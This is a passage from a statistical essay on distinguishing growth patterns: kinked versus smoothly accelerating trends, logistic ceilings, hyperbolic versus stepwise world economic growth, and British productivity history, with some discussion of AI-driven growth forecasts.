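At first, T is 36 months and p is 1/2. The line's squared miss is 6.75D², and the quadratic's is 1/16 of that, or 0.42D². After 18 more months, T is 54 months and p is 1/3. The line's squared miss is now 10.7D², and the quadratic's is 1/6 of that, or 1.78D². Each point now provides about 4.2 times as much evidence as before. If measurements arrive at the same rate, there are also 1.5 times as many points, so the total evidence is about 6.3 times as large.

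The next table applies this to an analyst who starts with 19 data points. The leads again exclude parameter penalties, and the last column assumes the break date is known.

| Months since the kink | Points | Expected lead over line | Expected lead over quadratic | Kink fits better than quadratic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 18 | 19 | 5.9 | 0.4 | 62% of series |
| 36 | 29 | 14 | 2.4 | 78% |
| 54 | 38 | 20 | 5.9 | 90% |

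So an analyst who can show after 18 months that growth sped up must wait another three years for equally strong evidence that it sped up at a kink rather than gradually.

The forecasts diverge long before then. A quadratic fitted to noise-free data from the first 36 months has a doubling time of 3.4 months at month 36, compared with 4 months for the kinked line. By month 54, the quadratic is 1.9 doublings above the kinked line, or 3.7 times as high. By month 72, it is 5.4 doublings above, or 43 times as high.

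It may seem odd that a gap of 3.7 times doesn't settle the matter. The reason is that the quadratic's own forecast is so uncertain. With n evenly spread points, its standard error at position x is

noise × √[(1 + 3x² + 5(3x² − 1)²/4)/n].

At the end of the original record x is 1, and with 19 points the standard error is 0.34 doublings. Eighteen months later x is 2, the sum in the brackets has grown from 9 to 164, and the standard error is about 1.5 doublings. A 95 percent interval then runs from about a seventh of the forecast to seven times the forecast. New measurements that fall 1.9 doublings below the forecast are only about 1.3 standard errors below it, so the analyst can keep the quadratic by refitting it with a little less curvature. The refitted quadratic typically misses the data by only 0.14 doublings over the whole record.

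If growth is accelerating smoothly, evidence accumulates slightly faster as the record gets longer. The analyst can keep moving the fitted kink to the middle of the record, but the gap between the kinked line and the curve still grows. The squared error per point rises with the fourth power of the record's length. Another 18 months make the record 1.5 times as long, which multiplies the squared error per point by 1.5⁴, or about 5. Because there are also 1.5 times as many points, the total evidence is multiplied by about 7.6.

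Collecting more data after the kink cannot make up for a short record before it. If the earlier record covers only six months, a single straight line at the new rate misses only those first few points. At the pace of the example, the kink's expected lead over the line then never exceeds 1.7, however long the analyst waits. Measuring older systems or finding older records would help more than waiting. A long wait also gives the growth rate time to change again, which would spoil a comparison that allows only one change.

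### Why a ceiling stays hidden until the midpoint

A logistic curve poses a similar problem, except that the analyst is looking for a slowdown from the initial growth rate r. Solving the logistic's growth rate, g = r(1 − y/K), for the ceiling K gives

K = y/(1 − g/r).

The estimate therefore depends on how much growth has already slowed, which early on is a small difference between two uncertain rates. The table shows how an error of 0.1 in the ratio g/r affects the estimate.

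| Level as share of ceiling | True g/r | Estimated ceiling if g/r is 0.1 too high | Estimated ceiling if g/r is 0.1 too low |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.95 | None | 0.33 times the truth |
| 12.5% | 0.875 | 5 times the truth | 0.56 times |
| 25% | 0.75 | 1.7 times | 0.71 times |
| 50% | 0.5 | 1.25 times | 0.83 times |
| 85% | 0.15 | 1.13 times | 0.89 times |

An error of 0.1 is not large, since an estimate of a 4-month doubling time from ten points spread over 18 months, with noise of half a doubling, has a standard error of about 12 percent.

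Plotting the levels on an ordinary scale makes the slowdown even harder to see. The post *Distinguishing logistic curves* plots a logistic with a ceiling of 1, up to its midpoint, against the exponential 0.51e^(0.69x), and the two never differ by more than 2 percent of the ceiling. On a logarithmic scale, the early values are clearly different. Five time units before the midpoint, the exponential is 2.4 times as high as the logistic, so accurate early measurements would show that growth had slowed.

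Cook (2025), in *Trying to fit a logistic curve*, shows how hard it is to estimate a logistic curve's ceiling from noisy early data. He drew 16 points from a logistic with a ceiling of 1 and added noise with a standard deviation of 0.05. When the points stopped at or before the midpoint, his fitting software failed to find an answer, and adding more points did not help. With points up to 88 percent of the ceiling, estimates of the ceiling over 1,000 runs ranged from 0.83 to 1.70, and with points up to 95 percent they ranged from 0.90 to 1.18. A commenter fitted 10,000 points from the early part of the curve, using a statistical method that always returns an answer. This gave a precise estimate of the growth rate but left the ceiling and midpoint uncertain, because a higher ceiling with a later midpoint produces nearly the same early curve.

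Debecker and Modis (1994), in *Determination of the Uncertainties in S-Curve Logistic Fits*, got more encouraging results when they tabulated the errors from some 35,000 fits to simulated logistic data. As a rule of thumb, if the data cover at least half of the curve and each point is accurate to better than 10 percent, the estimated ceiling will be within 20 percent of the true value with 90 percent confidence. This is consistent with Cook's result because his noise was 5 percent of the ceiling at every point, which is a 10 percent error at the midpoint and a larger one at every earlier point. Modis (2007), in *Strengths and weaknesses of S-curves*, restates the rule with 95 percent confidence instead of 90, so the rule is best treated as approximate.

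*Forecasting Energy Needs with Logistics* (Modis, 2024) gives three examples of how the ceiling of a fitted logistic becomes less uncertain as more of the curve becomes visible. Cumulative US oil production by fracking had covered 30 percent of its curve, and the uncertainty in its ceiling was plus or minus 30 percent at 95 percent confidence. For world energy consumption, which was 70 percent of the way up, the uncertainty was plus or minus 14 percent at 90 percent confidence. For conventional US oil, at 85 percent, it was plus or minus 2.8 percent at 95 percent confidence.

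These margins apply only if growth follows a single logistic throughout. US oil production followed one closely until about 2008, when the curve was 80 percent complete, and then fracking sharply increased output. Modis treats fracking as a separate process with its own logistic, which is reasonable in hindsight. But someone forecasting total US output in 2007 would have had a narrow interval around the wrong ceiling.

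*Sigmoids behaving badly* (Sandberg, Armstrong and colleagues, 2021) explains why even perfect early data may not reveal where growth will level off. A logistic curve assumes that the percentage growth rate falls from the start, in proportion to the level reached. The paper describes a different S-shaped curve, which grows exactly exponentially until it reaches half its ceiling and then slows. Curves of this kind with ceilings of 1, 2 and 5 can be identical until the lowest one reaches half its ceiling, so even infinitely many error-free measurements before then could not tell them apart. An analyst who fits a logistic to those measurements still gets an estimate of the ceiling, but it comes from the assumption that growth slows from the start.

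In one of their simulations, estimates from early data seem better than this, but they are weak evidence that the data contained much information. They took five noisy points from before the midpoint of a logistic with a ceiling of 1. Their estimates of the ceiling averaged 0.88 over 500 repetitions, or 1.04 when they supplied the true growth rate. But they had assumed beforehand that every ceiling between 0 and 2 was equally likely, and the average of that range is 1, so the estimates could be near 1 even if the five points added little information.

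Early estimates of the ceiling also tend to be too low. Sandberg and colleagues report that they drift towards twice the current level, which puts the estimated midpoint close to the present no matter when the analyst fits the curve. They suggest treating an early estimate as a lower bound. Modis had noticed the same bias and compensates by fitting the curve several times with different weights on the data, then keeping the highest plausible ceiling. Even so, one of his forecasts, for the number of American Nobel laureates, was 18 percent too low ten years later.

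This bias matters for the logistic curve that Ge, Bastani and Bastani fitted in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (2026) to METR's time horizons. The curve's midpoint fell on 6 June 2025, less than six months before the last model in their data. They accept that the data alone cannot rule out either continued exponential growth or a plateau.

### Slowing down without a peak

Even clear evidence of a slowdown doesn't show that growth will stop. *The turning point and end of an expanding epidemic* (Castro, Ares and colleagues, 2020) fitted a model of infection under lockdown to the number of active COVID-19 cases in Spain from 1 to 29 March 2020. In the model, the growth rate moves gradually from one constant value to another, as in the transition curves of the third section. If the second value is negative, cases peak. If it is positive, they keep growing, but more slowly.

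The model fitted the past data well, and the curve was visibly bending. Yet the model gave only a 26 percent probability that the lockdown would produce a peak, and a 74 percent probability that cases would keep growing. With the median parameter values, the model's formula slows growth from a doubling every 1.7 days to one every 31 days. The forecast was so uncertain because this final rate is close enough to zero that a small change in the parameters turns growth into decline.

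Cases in Spain peaked around 18 April. The government tightened the lockdown on 30 March, just after the data ended, so this does not clearly show that the forecast failed. Even after the peak, the date on which active cases would fall below 1,000 was still uncertain by about three months.

Better data would have helped only partly. Castro and colleagues simulated an epidemic without any noise, using parameters under which cases never stop growing. When they fitted the model to the growing phase alone, its forecasts still varied widely, and it gave a 3 percent chance that the lockdown would bring the epidemic under control. Adding more days of data did not always narrow the forecasts.

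### What an analyst can conclude at each stage

The first three rows use the example of a doubling time that falls from 7 to 4 months, with noise of half a doubling. The odds are averages, before any penalty for the number of parameters.

| Data available | Supported conclusion | Still undecided |
|---|---|---|
| 19 points, up to 18 months after the kink | Growth sped up, at odds of about 20 to 1 | Whether at a kink or smoothly |
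| 29 points, up to 36 months after | A kink is more likely than a quadratic, at about 3 to 1 | Which of the two forecasts to use |
| 38 points, up to 54 months after | A kink is more likely than a quadratic, at about 20 to 1 | Whether the change was instant or took some months, and when the next one will come |
| A logistic below a quarter of its ceiling | The early growth rate | The height of the ceiling, and whether there is one |
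| A logistic at its midpoint, each point accurate to 10% | The ceiling to within about 20%, if the curve is a logistic | Whether it is a logistic |
| A logistic at 85% of its ceiling, with accurate data | The ceiling to within a few percent, on the same condition | Whether a new method will start another rise |

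## World economic growth: hyperbola or sequence of exponentials

World output has the longest record of any growth series, and economists disagree about its shape. Some think growth has accelerated smoothly since prehistory, so that the Industrial Revolution was one stretch of a long hyperbola. Others think history consists of a few long periods of steady growth, each much faster than the one before. Both sides use nearly the same numbers, and most of the figures for years before 1500 are rough guesses.

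### More people, more ideas

The usual explanation for a hyperbola is that more people have more ideas. Kremer (1993), in *Population Growth and Technological Change*, turned this into a short model. An invention costs the same however many people use it. If everyone has the same chance of inventing something, technology A improves at a rate proportional to population p:

growth rate of A = gp,

where g is a constant. Kremer also assumes, following Malthus, that better technology leads to more people instead of higher incomes. The amount of land doesn't change, so output per person is A/p^(1 − α), where α is a constant below 1, and it falls as population grows. Population therefore rises until income is back at subsistence. For income to stay there, p^(1 − α) has to grow as fast as A, which gives

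growth rate of p = gp/(1 − α).

Twice as many people grow twice as fast. This is the hyperbola of the second section with B = 1.

Kremer tested the model on 37 periods between one million BC and 1990, comparing population growth in each period with population at its start. Each additional billion people was associated with 0.52 percentage points more annual growth (standard error 0.03). The intercept was almost zero, as the model predicts, and population accounted for 92 percent of the variation in growth. When Kremer gave longer periods more weight, the slope hardly changed, but the share of variation explained fell to 62 percent. Kremer also estimated B instead of assuming it. The weighted estimate was 1.03, or 1.22 without the two decades after 1970, and unweighted versions gave 1.43 and 0.91.

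These results rule out a single exponential but not several exponentials with breaks between them, which would also produce slow growth when population was small and fast growth when it was large.

Kremer looked for breaks using Chow tests, which compare one fit to the whole record with separate fits before and after a chosen date. The full record shows no significant break at 1800, but data ending in 1960 can show one, presumably because they leave out the later slowdown that offsets the earlier speed-up.

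Kremer also compares separate regions, which gives evidence that does not depend on the time series. Around 10,000 BC, rising seas cut off the Americas, Australia, Tasmania and the small Flinders Island from the Old World and from one another. If more people produce more ideas, the larger regions should have developed technology faster. By 1500 the Old World had the most advanced technology, followed by the Americas, Australia and Tasmania, and the people of Flinders Island had died out. If size made no difference, the chance of that order would be 1 in 120.

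The model fits the sizes of the gaps less well. When Kremer set it to match the Old World's population density, it gave the Americas 0.06 people per square kilometre, against an estimated 0.36. The sample is also small, with only five regions, which differed in climate, crops and animals as well as population. The comparison supports the idea that larger populations innovate faster, but it doesn't help determine whether growth accelerated smoothly or in steps.

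### A hyperbola with random shocks

Kremer's regression treats the noise in each period separately. In real history, a plague that kills a third of the population also slows growth afterwards, if growth depends on population. Roodman therefore built the shocks into the growth equation, this time for world output Y. Over a short time dt,

change in Y = (sY^(1 + B) + δY)dt + a random shock.

The constant δ allows for steady losses, such as forgotten knowledge, and the typical size of a shock grows with Y. Because a shock to output also changes later growth, the same equation can produce very different histories. Roodman's summary for Coefficient Giving describes a set of 20 simulations starting in 10,000 BC. Output reached infinity by 3000 BC in one run and had not done so by AD 5000 in others.

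Roodman's preferred fit uses 36 values from 10,000 BC to 2019, with one per decade after 1950. It gives the B of 0.55 mentioned earlier, with a standard error of 0.05, and puts the median date of infinity at 2047. The 95 percent interval of 16 years either way covers only uncertainty about that median and assumes the equation is right. Adding values back to one million BC, yearly values after 1950, or both gives a B from 0.43 to 0.63 and a date from 2041 to 2073.

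The equation fits far better than constant exponential growth, but Roodman formally tests no other alternative. Roodman also runs a more demanding expanding-window test, which simulates thousands of paths from each cutoff to the next date and checks where the actual value falls among them. If the equation is right, the 14 values tested should be spread evenly from the bottom of the simulated range to the top.

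Output in 1820 was at the 95th percentile of the simulations, and output in 1870 and 1913 was also above the 90th. If the model were right, three values in a row above the 90th percentile would appear somewhere among the 14 about 1% of the time. All four percentiles since 1990 were low. So growth sped up more abruptly in the nineteenth century than a hyperbola with ordinary shocks would suggest, and recent growth has been slower and steadier.

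### Hanson's growth modes

Hanson fitted exponentials to 54 estimates of world output since two million BC. In a sum of four exponentials, the doubling times are 230,000, 860, 58 and 15 years. The 58-year term has no obvious historical meaning and seems only to make the last transition more gradual. Hanson prefers three exponentials combined with the formula in the third section, which allows transitions to be sharp or gradual.

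| Mode | Doubling time | Start | Doublings of output during the mode | Speed-up over the previous mode |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hunting | 224,000 years | 2 million BC | 8.9 | – |
| Farming | 909 years | 4856 BC | 7.6 | 246 times |
| Industry | 6.3 years | 2020 | At least 9.2 | 144 times |

The start dates for farming and industry mark when each new mode overtakes the old one. Industry has the odd date of 2020 because its transition is so gradual that the world economy was still only halfway through it. Hanson argues that the transition to farming was sharper because farming competed with hunting for land and labour, whereas farming and industry helped each other, with better farming freeing workers for factories and factories improving farming.

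Hanson reports an average error of 1.7 percent for the three modes and 10 percent for the best hyperbola. These can't be errors in the level of output, because estimated population rose by only 5 percent between AD 200 and 600, whereas a farming economy that doubles every 909 years would have grown by 36 percent. The three modes still clearly fit better than the hyperbola. If the data points were independent, the improvement would be much larger than AIC's penalty for the five extra parameters. But the errors come in waves that last 500 to 1,500 years, so the points are not independent.

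The comparison also disadvantages the hyperbola because Hanson's version gives output as a function of the date, so a few bad centuries make the curve wrong for all later years. In Roodman's version, a bad century only delays the acceleration.

As an out-of-sample test, Hanson refitted both versions to data up to 1900. The sum of four exponentials forecast 35-fold growth in output by 2000, close to the actual 37-fold. The preferred version forecast only 22-fold growth because it put the industrial transition 40 years too late. The four-exponential forecast is impressive, but Hanson already had the twentieth-century data when he chose how many exponentials to use.

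### Both curves beside the record

The next table uses the published parameters to compare the two curves period by period. Actual growth comes from Roodman's output series. The figures for Roodman's curve are the growth rates that the fitted equation gives at each period's middle output level. The figures for Hanson's curve come from the three modes and their transitions.

| Period | Actual growth per year | Roodman's curve | Hanson's curve |
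|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000–5000 BC | 0.005% | 0.02% | 0.005% |
| 5000 BC–AD 1 | 0.07% | 0.05% | 0.07% |
| 1–1000 | 0.04% | 0.17% | 0.08% |
| 1000–1500 | 0.17% | 0.24% | 0.09% |
| 1500–1700 | 0.19% | 0.33% | 0.25% |
| 1700–1820 | 0.5% | 0.4% | 0.8% |
| 1820–1870 | 0.8% | 0.6% | 1.6% |
| 1870–1913 | 2.1% | 0.8% | 2.4% |
| 1913–1950 | 1.8% | 1.3% | 3.2% |
| 1950–1970 | 4.8% | 2.0% | 3.9% |
| 1970–1990 | 3.4% | 3.2% | 4.4% |
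| 1990–2010 | 3.4% | 4.6% | 5.0% |
| 2010–2019 | 3.5% | 6.1% | 5.4% |

Roodman's curve gives a growth rate about four times too high for the first millennium and less than half the actual rate for 1870–1913 and 1950–1970. Hanson's curve follows the early record more closely. Its growth rates for 1800 to 2000 look too high partly because Hanson's data add about 0.7 percentage points a year over that period to account for new and better goods.

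Actual growth leveled off after 1970, but neither curve shows this. Hanson's industrial mode eventually grows by 11 percent a year, so the preferred version of the sequence of exponentials also requires growth to keep rising throughout the twenty-first century. The four-exponential version does better because its growth settles at 4.6 percent a year (a doubling time of 15 years) before removing the allowance for better goods.

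### How the early figures are made

The early rows of the table are based on very little evidence. For population since 10,000 BC, both Kremer and Roodman mainly use a 1978 atlas by Colin McEvedy and Richard Jones. The atlas's figures for dates after 200 BC are sums of regional estimates, which draw on sources such as Roman and Chinese censuses. Its earlier figures are based on archaeology and anthropology.

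For even earlier dates, researchers multiply a guessed population density by a guessed inhabited area. The usual figure of one million people in 300,000 BC is 0.012 people per square kilometre times 85 million square kilometres.

Hanson's hunting mode depends on about three population figures, and one of them may contain a calculation error. It is an estimate of half a million people, which Hanson places at 750,000 BC. Roodman multiplied the density and area given in the original source and got 9.65 million. That is more than twice the usual figure for 10,000 BC, so if it were right, population would have fallen during what Hanson treats as a long period of steady growth.

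Early output figures are mostly derived from population figures. DeLong (1998), whose series Hanson uses, took population from Kremer. To estimate income per person before 1820, DeLong assumed that the link between income and population growth seen in the nineteenth and early twentieth centuries also held earlier. Roodman instead starts from the economist Angus Maddison's income estimates for the years 1, 1000 and 1500, sets income in 10,000 BC at a subsistence level of 400 dollars, and fills the gaps by assuming that income rose in step with population. In Roodman's preferred series, 18 of the 21 output values before 1500 use income figures filled in this way. The method makes income fall slightly between 1300 and 1400, although historians think the Black Death raised incomes in Europe.

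Interpolated values are not independent evidence. Suppose historians have evidence for population only in the years 1 and 1000, which gives one growth rate. If someone fills in a value for every century in between by assuming exponential growth, the series has ten identical growth rates. A regression then treats them as ten independent measurements, which makes the result look about three times as precise as it is. They also favour steady growth, because whoever filled them in assumed it. Kremer points out that this kind of interpolation would bias the results against the hyperbola.

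Population estimates by different authors rarely differ by more than 30 percent, but this agreement offers little reassurance that they are accurate, because Roodman attributes it to generations of authors copying and adjusting earlier figures. Maddison relied heavily on the McEvedy and Jones atlas for the years before 1500, according to What We Owe the Future's *How have global population and GDP per capita changed over human history* (2023). Kremer, DeLong, Hanson and Roodman therefore all depend on much the same population figures.

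### The record without its doubtful parts

The strongest challenge to the hyperbola is Garfinkel's *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?* (2020), which traced Kremer's population figures for 10,000 to 400 BC to a single speculative paragraph in an older book. Garfinkel accepts that growth sped up around the Industrial Revolution, which every theory has to explain. But a hyperbola also requires growth to have been accelerating for thousands of years before that, so Garfinkel estimated B using only the population figures up to 1700.

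The confidence interval ran from about −0.2 to 0.5, which excludes Kremer's value of 1 and, narrowly, Roodman's 0.55. It includes zero, the value for a plain exponential, so without the industrial era the population figures do not show that growth was accelerating. Kremer had found a significant link between population and growth well before 1800, but those samples began a million years ago and so include the change from hunting to farming, which a sequence of exponentials also explains.

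In the discussion below Garfinkel's post, the AI researcher Paul Christiano defended continuous acceleration but agreed that the evidence from before 1500 is weak. The case depends heavily on the population estimate for AD 1. Kremer's figures put world population at 4 million in 10,000 BC, 170 million in AD 1 and 425 million in 1500, so average growth rose from 0.037 percent a year before AD 1 to 0.061 percent after it. If the population in AD 1 was 231 million, 36 percent above Kremer's figure, average growth was the same in both periods. A database that Roodman uses to weight the observations gives the estimate for that year a margin of error of 75 percent either way.

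Roodman checked for errors in the early data by multiplying or dividing every output value by a factor that shrinks smoothly from 2.7 in 10,000 BC to almost 1 today. B stayed between 0.49 and 0.62, and the median date stayed between 2043 and 2050. A gradual distortion of the whole series would therefore barely change these estimates. The check does not cover an error in one important value, such as the one for AD 1, which can still create or remove an acceleration in the centuries around it.

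Dropping the figures for AD 1 to 1500 does not help either side much. As Christiano points out, it removes some evidence for long-run acceleration, but also some of the main evidence against it. The table above shows that growth in the first millennium was slower than in the five thousand years before it, which fits a hyperbola badly.

Garfinkel also looked at archaeological data that use the number of radiocarbon-dated remains as a proxy for population. Several regions show a burst of growth that the researchers link to the arrival of intensive farming. Christiano doubts that such counts can track population while people are changing how they live and what they leave behind. Garfinkel thinks there is about a one-in-three chance that the data are nearly useless for this question.

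The two also disagree about which reading needs more evidence. Christiano thinks that a sequence of exponentials has many more parameters than a hyperbola, and that its main support is a traditional belief in agricultural and industrial "revolutions". Christiano had fitted pairs of unrelated curves to simulated histories from smooth, noisy growth models, and the fits often looked convincing even though the simulated growth had no breaks. Garfinkel thinks one simple equation is unlikely to describe the economies of foragers, farmers and factory workers, because they worked so differently.

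Christiano's best evidence comes from after 1500, when the data are better. The growth rate rose in nearly every period until 1970, so three exponentials with sharp breaks fit badly. Garfinkel replies that the change from a farming to an industrial economy could have taken several centuries, and that crops from the Americas, such as potatoes and maize, helped to raise population at the start. With such a long transition, a sequence of exponentials is almost indistinguishable from a hyperbola between 1500 and 1970. The two differ mainly before 1500, when the data are too poor to choose between them.

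### Why growth stopped accelerating

World output was more than five times as high in 2019 as in 1970, yet it was growing no faster. If growth had followed a hyperbola with a B of 0.55, it should have become about two and a half times as fast, so supporters of the hyperbola need to explain why it did not.

In Kremer's full model, the acceleration of population brings about its own end. Population takes time to respond to better technology, so as technology improves faster, incomes rise above subsistence. Once people are rich enough, they have fewer children, and population growth slows. This mechanism doesn't by itself explain why output per person has grown so steadily.

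Davidson (2021), in *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?*, uses the same change in family size to explain that steadiness. Until about 1880, more ideas led to more output, more output to more people, and more people to more ideas. After that, people in the richest countries responded to higher incomes by having fewer children, which broke the loop. The number of researchers kept growing, but each improvement in technology took more research than the last. These two effects roughly balanced, so output per person in the leading economies has grown by about 2 percent a year since about 1900. Davidson's *Some thoughts on David Roodman's model of economic growth* argues that the same models can therefore explain both the long acceleration and the steady growth that followed.

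On this account, growth accelerated smoothly until the mechanism behind it stopped working, at a time we can roughly date, so each reading is right about part of the record. That date is too early for the world as a whole, since world output kept accelerating until the 1960s. Poorer countries may account for part of the delay, because their birth rates fell later and their economies were catching up with richer ones.

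Roodman thinks steady growth may need more explanation. If production depends on people, machines and technology, and output adds to all of them, growth normally speeds up or dies away. It stays constant only if the feedback has exactly the right strength or the economist assumes that one input grows steadily by itself. Roodman therefore does not rule out that the steady growth of the past two centuries in countries such as the United States is a temporary departure from a longer acceleration.

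A sequence of exponentials needs no special explanation for steady growth, because each mode has a constant rate, but it leaves open why new modes begin. Hanson suggests that a new mode may become possible only when the economy reaches a certain size, density or level of technology. Models with a single continuous mechanism can also produce what looks like a break. In *Was an Industrial Revolution Inevitable?*, Jones (1999) studies one in which technology and population grow for thousands of years with hardly any change in living standards, which then rise dramatically.

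### Forecasting the next acceleration

Hanson uses the past growth modes to forecast the next one. If the next mode speeds up growth by as much as one of the earlier transitions did, the doubling time of world output will fall from 6.3 years to between 1.3 and 2.3 weeks. To estimate when it will begin, Hanson assumes that output will double about as many times in the current mode as it did in an earlier one. Comparisons with the hunting and farming modes gave 1996 and 1976, both already past when Hanson revised the paper in 2000. A comparison with the growth of animal brains before humans gave 2072.

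Two or three past transitions are too few for a reliable forecast, and any forecast depends on how they are modelled. The four-exponential version gives doubling times from about two and a half weeks to four years.

Over very long periods, Hanson's steps still follow a hyperbola. Between hunting and farming, the growth rate doubled 7.9 times after output had doubled 8.9 times, so B is 7.9/8.9, or about 0.9. For the next transition, B is about 0.95. If such steps continued without limit, each mode would be far shorter than the last and output would reach infinity at a finite date, as Roodman also points out. So a sequence of exponentials does not by itself make further acceleration unlikely.

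Davidson asks whether world output will grow by more than 30 percent in any year before 2100. Roodman's equation, which extends the long acceleration in growth, gives even odds of this by 2043. Extending the steady growth of the past 150 years instead gives a little over 2 percent a year. On the historical trends alone, Davidson gives some weight to both projections, with more weight on the steady trend for the near future, because its data are newer and better, and more on the long acceleration for distant dates.

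Davidson cites a survey in which economists expected income per person to grow by an average of 2.1 percent a year until 2100. All of them thought it at least 90 percent likely that the average would stay below 5 percent. But the survey included growth rates only for the twentieth century, and few if any of the economists specialised in such long-term forecasts.

Davidson's argument for faster growth depends more on the mechanism than on the fitted curves. If AI systems could do most of the work people do, including research, more output would again fund more researchers, and the old feedback loop would restart. The main uncertainty, which better estimates of ancient population would not settle, is whether AI can replace people widely enough. A few tasks that still need humans could hold back the rest.

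The two readings also differ in how much warning an acceleration would give. On a hyperbola with a B of 0.55, growth takes about 12 years to rise from 10 percent a year to 30 percent. In Hanson's illustration of a new mode, the first visible sign is a year in which the growth rate is 6 percent higher than before, for example 3.7 percent instead of 3.5. Within six years of that sign, the economy has grown by a larger factor than in the previous two million years.

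## British productivity and computing power: two better-measured series

Most figures for world output before 1500 are guesses, but some narrower series are more reliable. England has wage and population records from the thirteenth century onwards, and calculating machines can be timed. These data show clearly that growth sped up, and roughly when. Researchers still disagree about how sudden and how large the changes were, partly because they have different ideas of what unchanged growth looks like.

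### England from 1250 to 1870

Bouscasse, Nakamura and Steinsson (2021), in *When Did Growth Begin?*, estimate English productivity decade by decade, mainly from population and the real wages of unskilled building workers. Land is fixed, so wages fall as population grows unless productivity rises. In the simplest version of their model,

log wage = constant + log productivity − α × log labour.

The Black Death provides an estimate of 0.70 for α, because it dominated the changes in wages and population between the 1340s and the 1360s. With that value, halving the population raises wages by 62 percent if productivity stays the same. Any wage change that population cannot explain counts as a change in productivity. In 1630, wages and population were almost exactly what they had been in 1300, which suggests that productivity had not grown in between. After 1630, wages were higher than the old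 relationship predicts.

The full model adds capital and lets population respond to income. Productivity receives random shocks and grows at an average rate that can change twice. Bouscasse and colleagues fix the second change at 1810 and estimate the date of the first from the data, allowing any date between 1550 and 1800. The most likely date is 1600. But in the simple version, the probability that the change came before 1640 is only 60 percent, and the probability that it came before 1680 is 73 percent.

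The size of the second change depends heavily on the model. The table gives productivity growth in percent per decade, with 95 percent intervals in brackets.

| Version of the model | Before first break | Between breaks | From 1810 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Land and labour only | 0 (−1 to 2) | 4 (2 to 9) | 19 (17 to 22) |
| With capital | 0 (−1 to 1) | 3 (1 to 5) | 16 (11 to 20) |
| With capital, and land mattering less after 1760 | 0 (−1 to 1) | 2 (1 to 4) | 5 (3 to 8) |

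Bouscasse and colleagues prefer the last row. Steam engines replaced horses, firewood and muscle with coal, so a growing population ran short of land less quickly. If the model ignores this, rapid population growth should have pushed wages down sharply, and only a huge rise in productivity can explain why they rose. Allowing for the switch to coal shrinks the 1810 break from 13 percentage points per decade to 3.

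The estimates also fell from one version of the paper to the next. The 2021 abstract, reproduced in Marginal Revolution's *When Did Growth Begin?* (2021), gave 4 percent per decade after 1600, followed by a rapid acceleration. The 2023 version by Bouscasse and colleagues gave 3 and then 6 percent, and their published 2025 version starts from 2 percent.

None of this tests a break against smooth acceleration, because the model assumes a constant average rate within each period. The estimate of zero growth before 1600 does not rule out a hyperbola either, because Kremer's world population figures imply productivity growth of about 0.4 percent per decade between 1200 and 1500, which is well inside the interval around zero.

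### How sudden was the Industrial Revolution?

In 1962 the economic historians Phyllis Deane and W. A. Cole published estimates that showed growth accelerating dramatically during the Industrial Revolution. Nicholas Crafts and Knick Harley later lowered the growth estimates for that period. Estimates of the economy's size in the mid-nineteenth century hardly changed, according to *The Quest for the Industrial Revolution*. If growth before then was slower, the economy must already have been larger in the eighteenth century, and more of its growth must have come earlier.

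Crafts estimated that output per person grew 0.31 percent a year in 1700–1760 and 0.35 percent in 1780–1801. Total output growth nearly doubled between the same periods, from 0.69 to 1.32 percent a year, because population was growing faster. An analyst looking for a break in the late eighteenth century could therefore find one in total output but not in output per person. Later annual estimates in *British economic growth and the business cycle 1700 1850* broadly agree with Crafts and Harley about long-run growth.

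In *Six Centuries of British Economic Growth*, Crafts and Mills (2017) fitted straight segments to the logarithm of yearly output per person from 1270 to 1913. They also allowed for a jump at the Black Death, which raised output per person by 36 percent without changing its growth rate.

| Period | Growth per year | 95 percent interval |
|---|---|---|
| Before 1663 | 0.03% | 0.00 to 0.06 |
| 1663–1707 | 0.84% | 0.68 to 1.00 |
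| 1707–1822 | 0.27% | 0.21 to 0.33 |
| After 1822 | 1.03% | 0.97 to 1.09 |

These results fit neither a single take-off nor a steady acceleration, since growth fell by two-thirds after 1707 and stayed low for more than a century. But the intervals are narrower than the data justify, because Crafts and Mills calculated them as if the break dates were known. They had chosen the dates by eye, starting from historians' descriptions of the same data and checking nearby years. They report that another team, which allowed only two breaks and extended the series to 2011, dated the breaks to 1582 and 1853.

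Crafts and Mills also fitted a smooth trend whose growth rate can change a little every year. The standard error of that growth rate is about 0.8 percentage points for most of the record, and no difference in growth between periods is statistically significant. The precision in the table therefore comes largely from assuming that growth was constant between breaks.

The best-fitting curve for total output has both a break and a gradual change. Crafts and Mills replaced the straight segment after 1781 with a cubic curve on the logarithmic scale. Their coefficients imply that growth jumps in 1781 from about 0.6 to between 1.3 and 1.4 percent a year, then rises smoothly to a peak of 2.27 percent in 1857 and declines. Judging by the published residuals, the cubic is better than the straight segment by roughly 10 points in AIC but by much less in BIC, which penalizes each parameter by about 6.5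 points for 644 yearly values. For output per person after 1822, the cubic did not improve the fit.

The choice of trend also affects whether the errors look like permanent shocks. *Trends and Cycles in British Industrial Production, 1700–1913* (Crafts, Leybourne and Mills, 1989) began an exchange in which Greasley and Oxley argued that 1780–1851 was a distinct epoch, because only then did shocks to industrial output have lasting effects. Crafts and Mills also could not rule out permanent shocks in almost the same years when they used a straight trend, but they could when they used a cubic trend from 1782 to 1913. A straight line that fits badly leaves long runs of errors, which are easily mistaken for permanent shocks.

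### Productivity that grows by constant amounts

All these studies treat a constant percentage growth rate as the normal state. Philippon (2022), in *Additive Growth*, argues that productivity normally rises by a constant amount. If US productivity is set to 1 in 1947, it has risen by about 0.0245 a year since. That was growth of about 2.5 percent a year at first, but only half that rate once productivity had doubled. On this view, the US productivity slowdown that economists have tried to explain is the decline in percentage growth that results from constant yearly gains.

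Philippon fitted a straight line and an exponential to US productivity for 1947–1983. Both fit those years about equally well, but the straight line forecast 1984–2019 well and the exponential forecast was far too high. Philippon then ran a version of the expanding-window test on data from 1890 to 2019. Each year's forecast extends a weighted average of past growth, measured in percentages for the exponential model and in absolute amounts for the additive model. The exponential model's typical error was 24 percent larger than the additive model's at ten years ahead and 44 percent larger at twenty. The additive model also forecast better in all 23 countries tested.

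In a 2023 revision, Philippon tested whether the additive model's better forecasts could be luck by simulating 5,000 histories of 73 years with exponential growth. The additive model forecast slightly better in a quarter of them, but its advantage was as large as in the postwar US data in only 2 percent. Among histories in which growth slowed, it was that large in 4 percent. But that group includes even the slightest slowdown, and every simulated history has one constant average growth rate. The test is therefore stronger evidence against a single exponential than against an exponential with a break. Philippon reports that the additive model still forecasts better when both models may have breaks, and that it needs fewer of them.

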